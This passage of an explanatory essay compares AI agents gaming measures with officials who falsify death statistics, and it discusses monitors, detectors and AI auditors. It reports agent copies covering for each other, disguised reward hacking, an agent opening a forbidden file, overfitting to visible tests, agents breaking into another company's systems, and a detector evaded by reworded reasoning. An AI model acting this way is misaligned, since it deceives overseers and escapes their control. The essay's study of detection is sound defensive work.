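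*Coordination* is risky for people. A leader who wants to reclassify 40 deaths needs help from clerks and doctors, any of whom could report him. Copies of one AI model have the same training, so they may be less likely to report each other. The July incident shows that agents can cooperate on a large scale, and METR's account of one copy asking another to hide evidence suggests that they can also try to cover for each other. It is unknown whether copies would reliably keep a secret. Agents that coordinate on a message board also leave a written record, unlike officials who talk in private.

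Fear of punishment keeps many doctors from falsifying death certificates, but an AI agent has no career or family to protect. Developers can penalise it in training when they catch it cheating, but this may teach it to hide the cheating instead of stopping. Suppose an agent gains one point for a successful hack and loses five for a detected one. If the detector catches 83% of hacks, the agent loses about four points per attempt on average. If it can disguise its hacks so that the detector catches only 9%, it gains about half a point, so training rewards hidden cheating. METR approves of OpenAI's decision not to train its models against their written reasoning because such training would give the models a reason to hide what they are doing.

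The two detection rates in this example are real. Belenky and colleagues built a small detector that caught 83% of hacks when it could read an agent's reasoning and 9% when it could see only the agent's actions and their results. It wrongly flagged 5% of honest runs in both cases. But the researchers removed the reasoning themselves and didn't show that an agent would learn to leave it out.

### Are AI systems easier to inspect than people?

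Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying “What failure looks like”*, argues that people who tamper with a measure tend to get caught because human institutions are at least somewhat easy to understand. His example is CompStat, the New York police's crime statistics system, where officers' manipulation was eventually discovered. He expected AI systems to be harder to catch because researchers can't easily tell why the systems act as they do.

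Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that machine-learning systems are far more interpretable than humans. Researchers can record every number inside a neural network, change any of them and run the network again, which nobody can do with a surgeon's brain. He argued that tampering shouldn't become much harder to catch if AI systems replace individual officials. He granted that a single system replacing a whole institution would probably be less interpretable than that institution.

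Another reader, Ofer, objected that people can have access to the numbers without understanding them. It is easier to find out why a newspaper editor put a story on the front page than why Facebook's algorithm showed somebody a post, because you can question the editor and his colleagues. Clarke accepted that the scenario was closer to AI replacing individuals, but he wasn't sure that the institutions would stay understandable. A human organisation trains people from the bottom up, whereas one made of AI systems could copy its chief executive into every junior post. Competition might favour an arrangement like this that outsiders couldn't follow. Shah largely agreed. He still expected AI organisations to consist of separate parts with separate jobs, which would help outsiders follow them, but he called this "not a particularly strong argument".

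Six years later, Shah seems to have been right that developers would train AI systems to communicate in ordinary language. Today's agents write out much of their reasoning in it, so people can question them somewhat as they would question the editor. METR had access to GPT-5.6 Sol's unedited reasoning, which no investigator ever had for a provincial leader who moved deaths between categories.

An agent's reasoning doesn't always reliably predict what it will do. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 had to design a protein for a manager who was assessing its abilities. After seven of its designs had failed, it wrote that it shouldn't look at a colleague's work, then opened the colleague's file in the next step. A monitor would have caught this only by checking the model's actions as well as its reasoning.

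### AI systems as auditors

People can't read everything that thousands of agents write, but other AI systems can. Cole and colleagues, for example, had language models read all 2,912 of their trials. Karnofsky suggests giving the auditing system more resources than the one it supervises, or checking a random sample of work with extra care. Hospitals never had a comparable review of every surgeon's decision to refuse a patient.

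Belenky and colleagues estimate that their detector costs roughly a ten-thousandth as much per run as a leading language model, so a company could afford to use it on every run. If 1.3% of 10,000 runs contained cheating, the detector would correctly flag about 108 of the 130 runs with cheating and wrongly flag about 490 runs without it. A person or a stronger model would still have to check the flagged runs, but there would be about 600 of them instead of 10,000.

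Such auditing has the same weakness as other measures, because an agent could learn to satisfy the auditor. When a language model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected hacks to sound neutral, leaving the actions unchanged, the detector missed 7 of them. Larger language models that judged the same kind of recordings depended less on the reasoning, but they also caught fewer hacks without it (44%) than with it (62%). *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) calls current methods of evaluating reward hacking underdeveloped, because many of them rely on language models that inspect an agent's reasoning afterward. It is one of several recent attempts to build tests in which researchers can verify a hack directly.

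### Measures that the system cannot reach

Independent recorders protected the count of road deaths from tampering by carmakers, and a separate scoring system can protect a test from an AI agent in the same way. Cole and colleagues also did what Manheim calls pre-gaming. Before accepting a task, they instructed agents to get the highest score they could without doing the engineering, and in some trials gave them the checking code. They fixed or rejected tasks that failed their reviews. Of the roughly 400 tasks that passed the automatic checks, they kept 26. Tampering did not undermine the score as a measure of how well agents did on these tasks.

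Cole and colleagues also scored the agents on hidden cases. On average, the models scored 18 points lower on these than on the cases they could practise on, mostly without cheating. One model had to speed up a program that runs other programs, and it sped up the practice programs instead. If they had published the scores on the visible cases instead, every model would have looked better, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which fitted its work most closely to those cases, would have moved from eighth place to fifth.

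Such protection takes effort and can fail. OpenAI had put its agents in separate environments, but they still communicated with one another and broke into another company's systems. The better an agent is at hacking, the less its developers can assume that it cannot reach a record. Hardly any current agent could alter a country's death register along with the matching records of pension schemes and insurers, and whether a future one could is unknown.

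A more immediate risk is that people will give AI systems access to the records used to judge them because it is convenient. A hospital could let an AI system recommend treatments without giving it access to death certificates, which it doesn't need for that job. But recording diagnoses is tedious, and the hospital may want the system to do that too. If the hospital then judged the system by its standardised death ratio, the system could lower the ratio by recording patients as sicker than they were, as hospital staff could before it.
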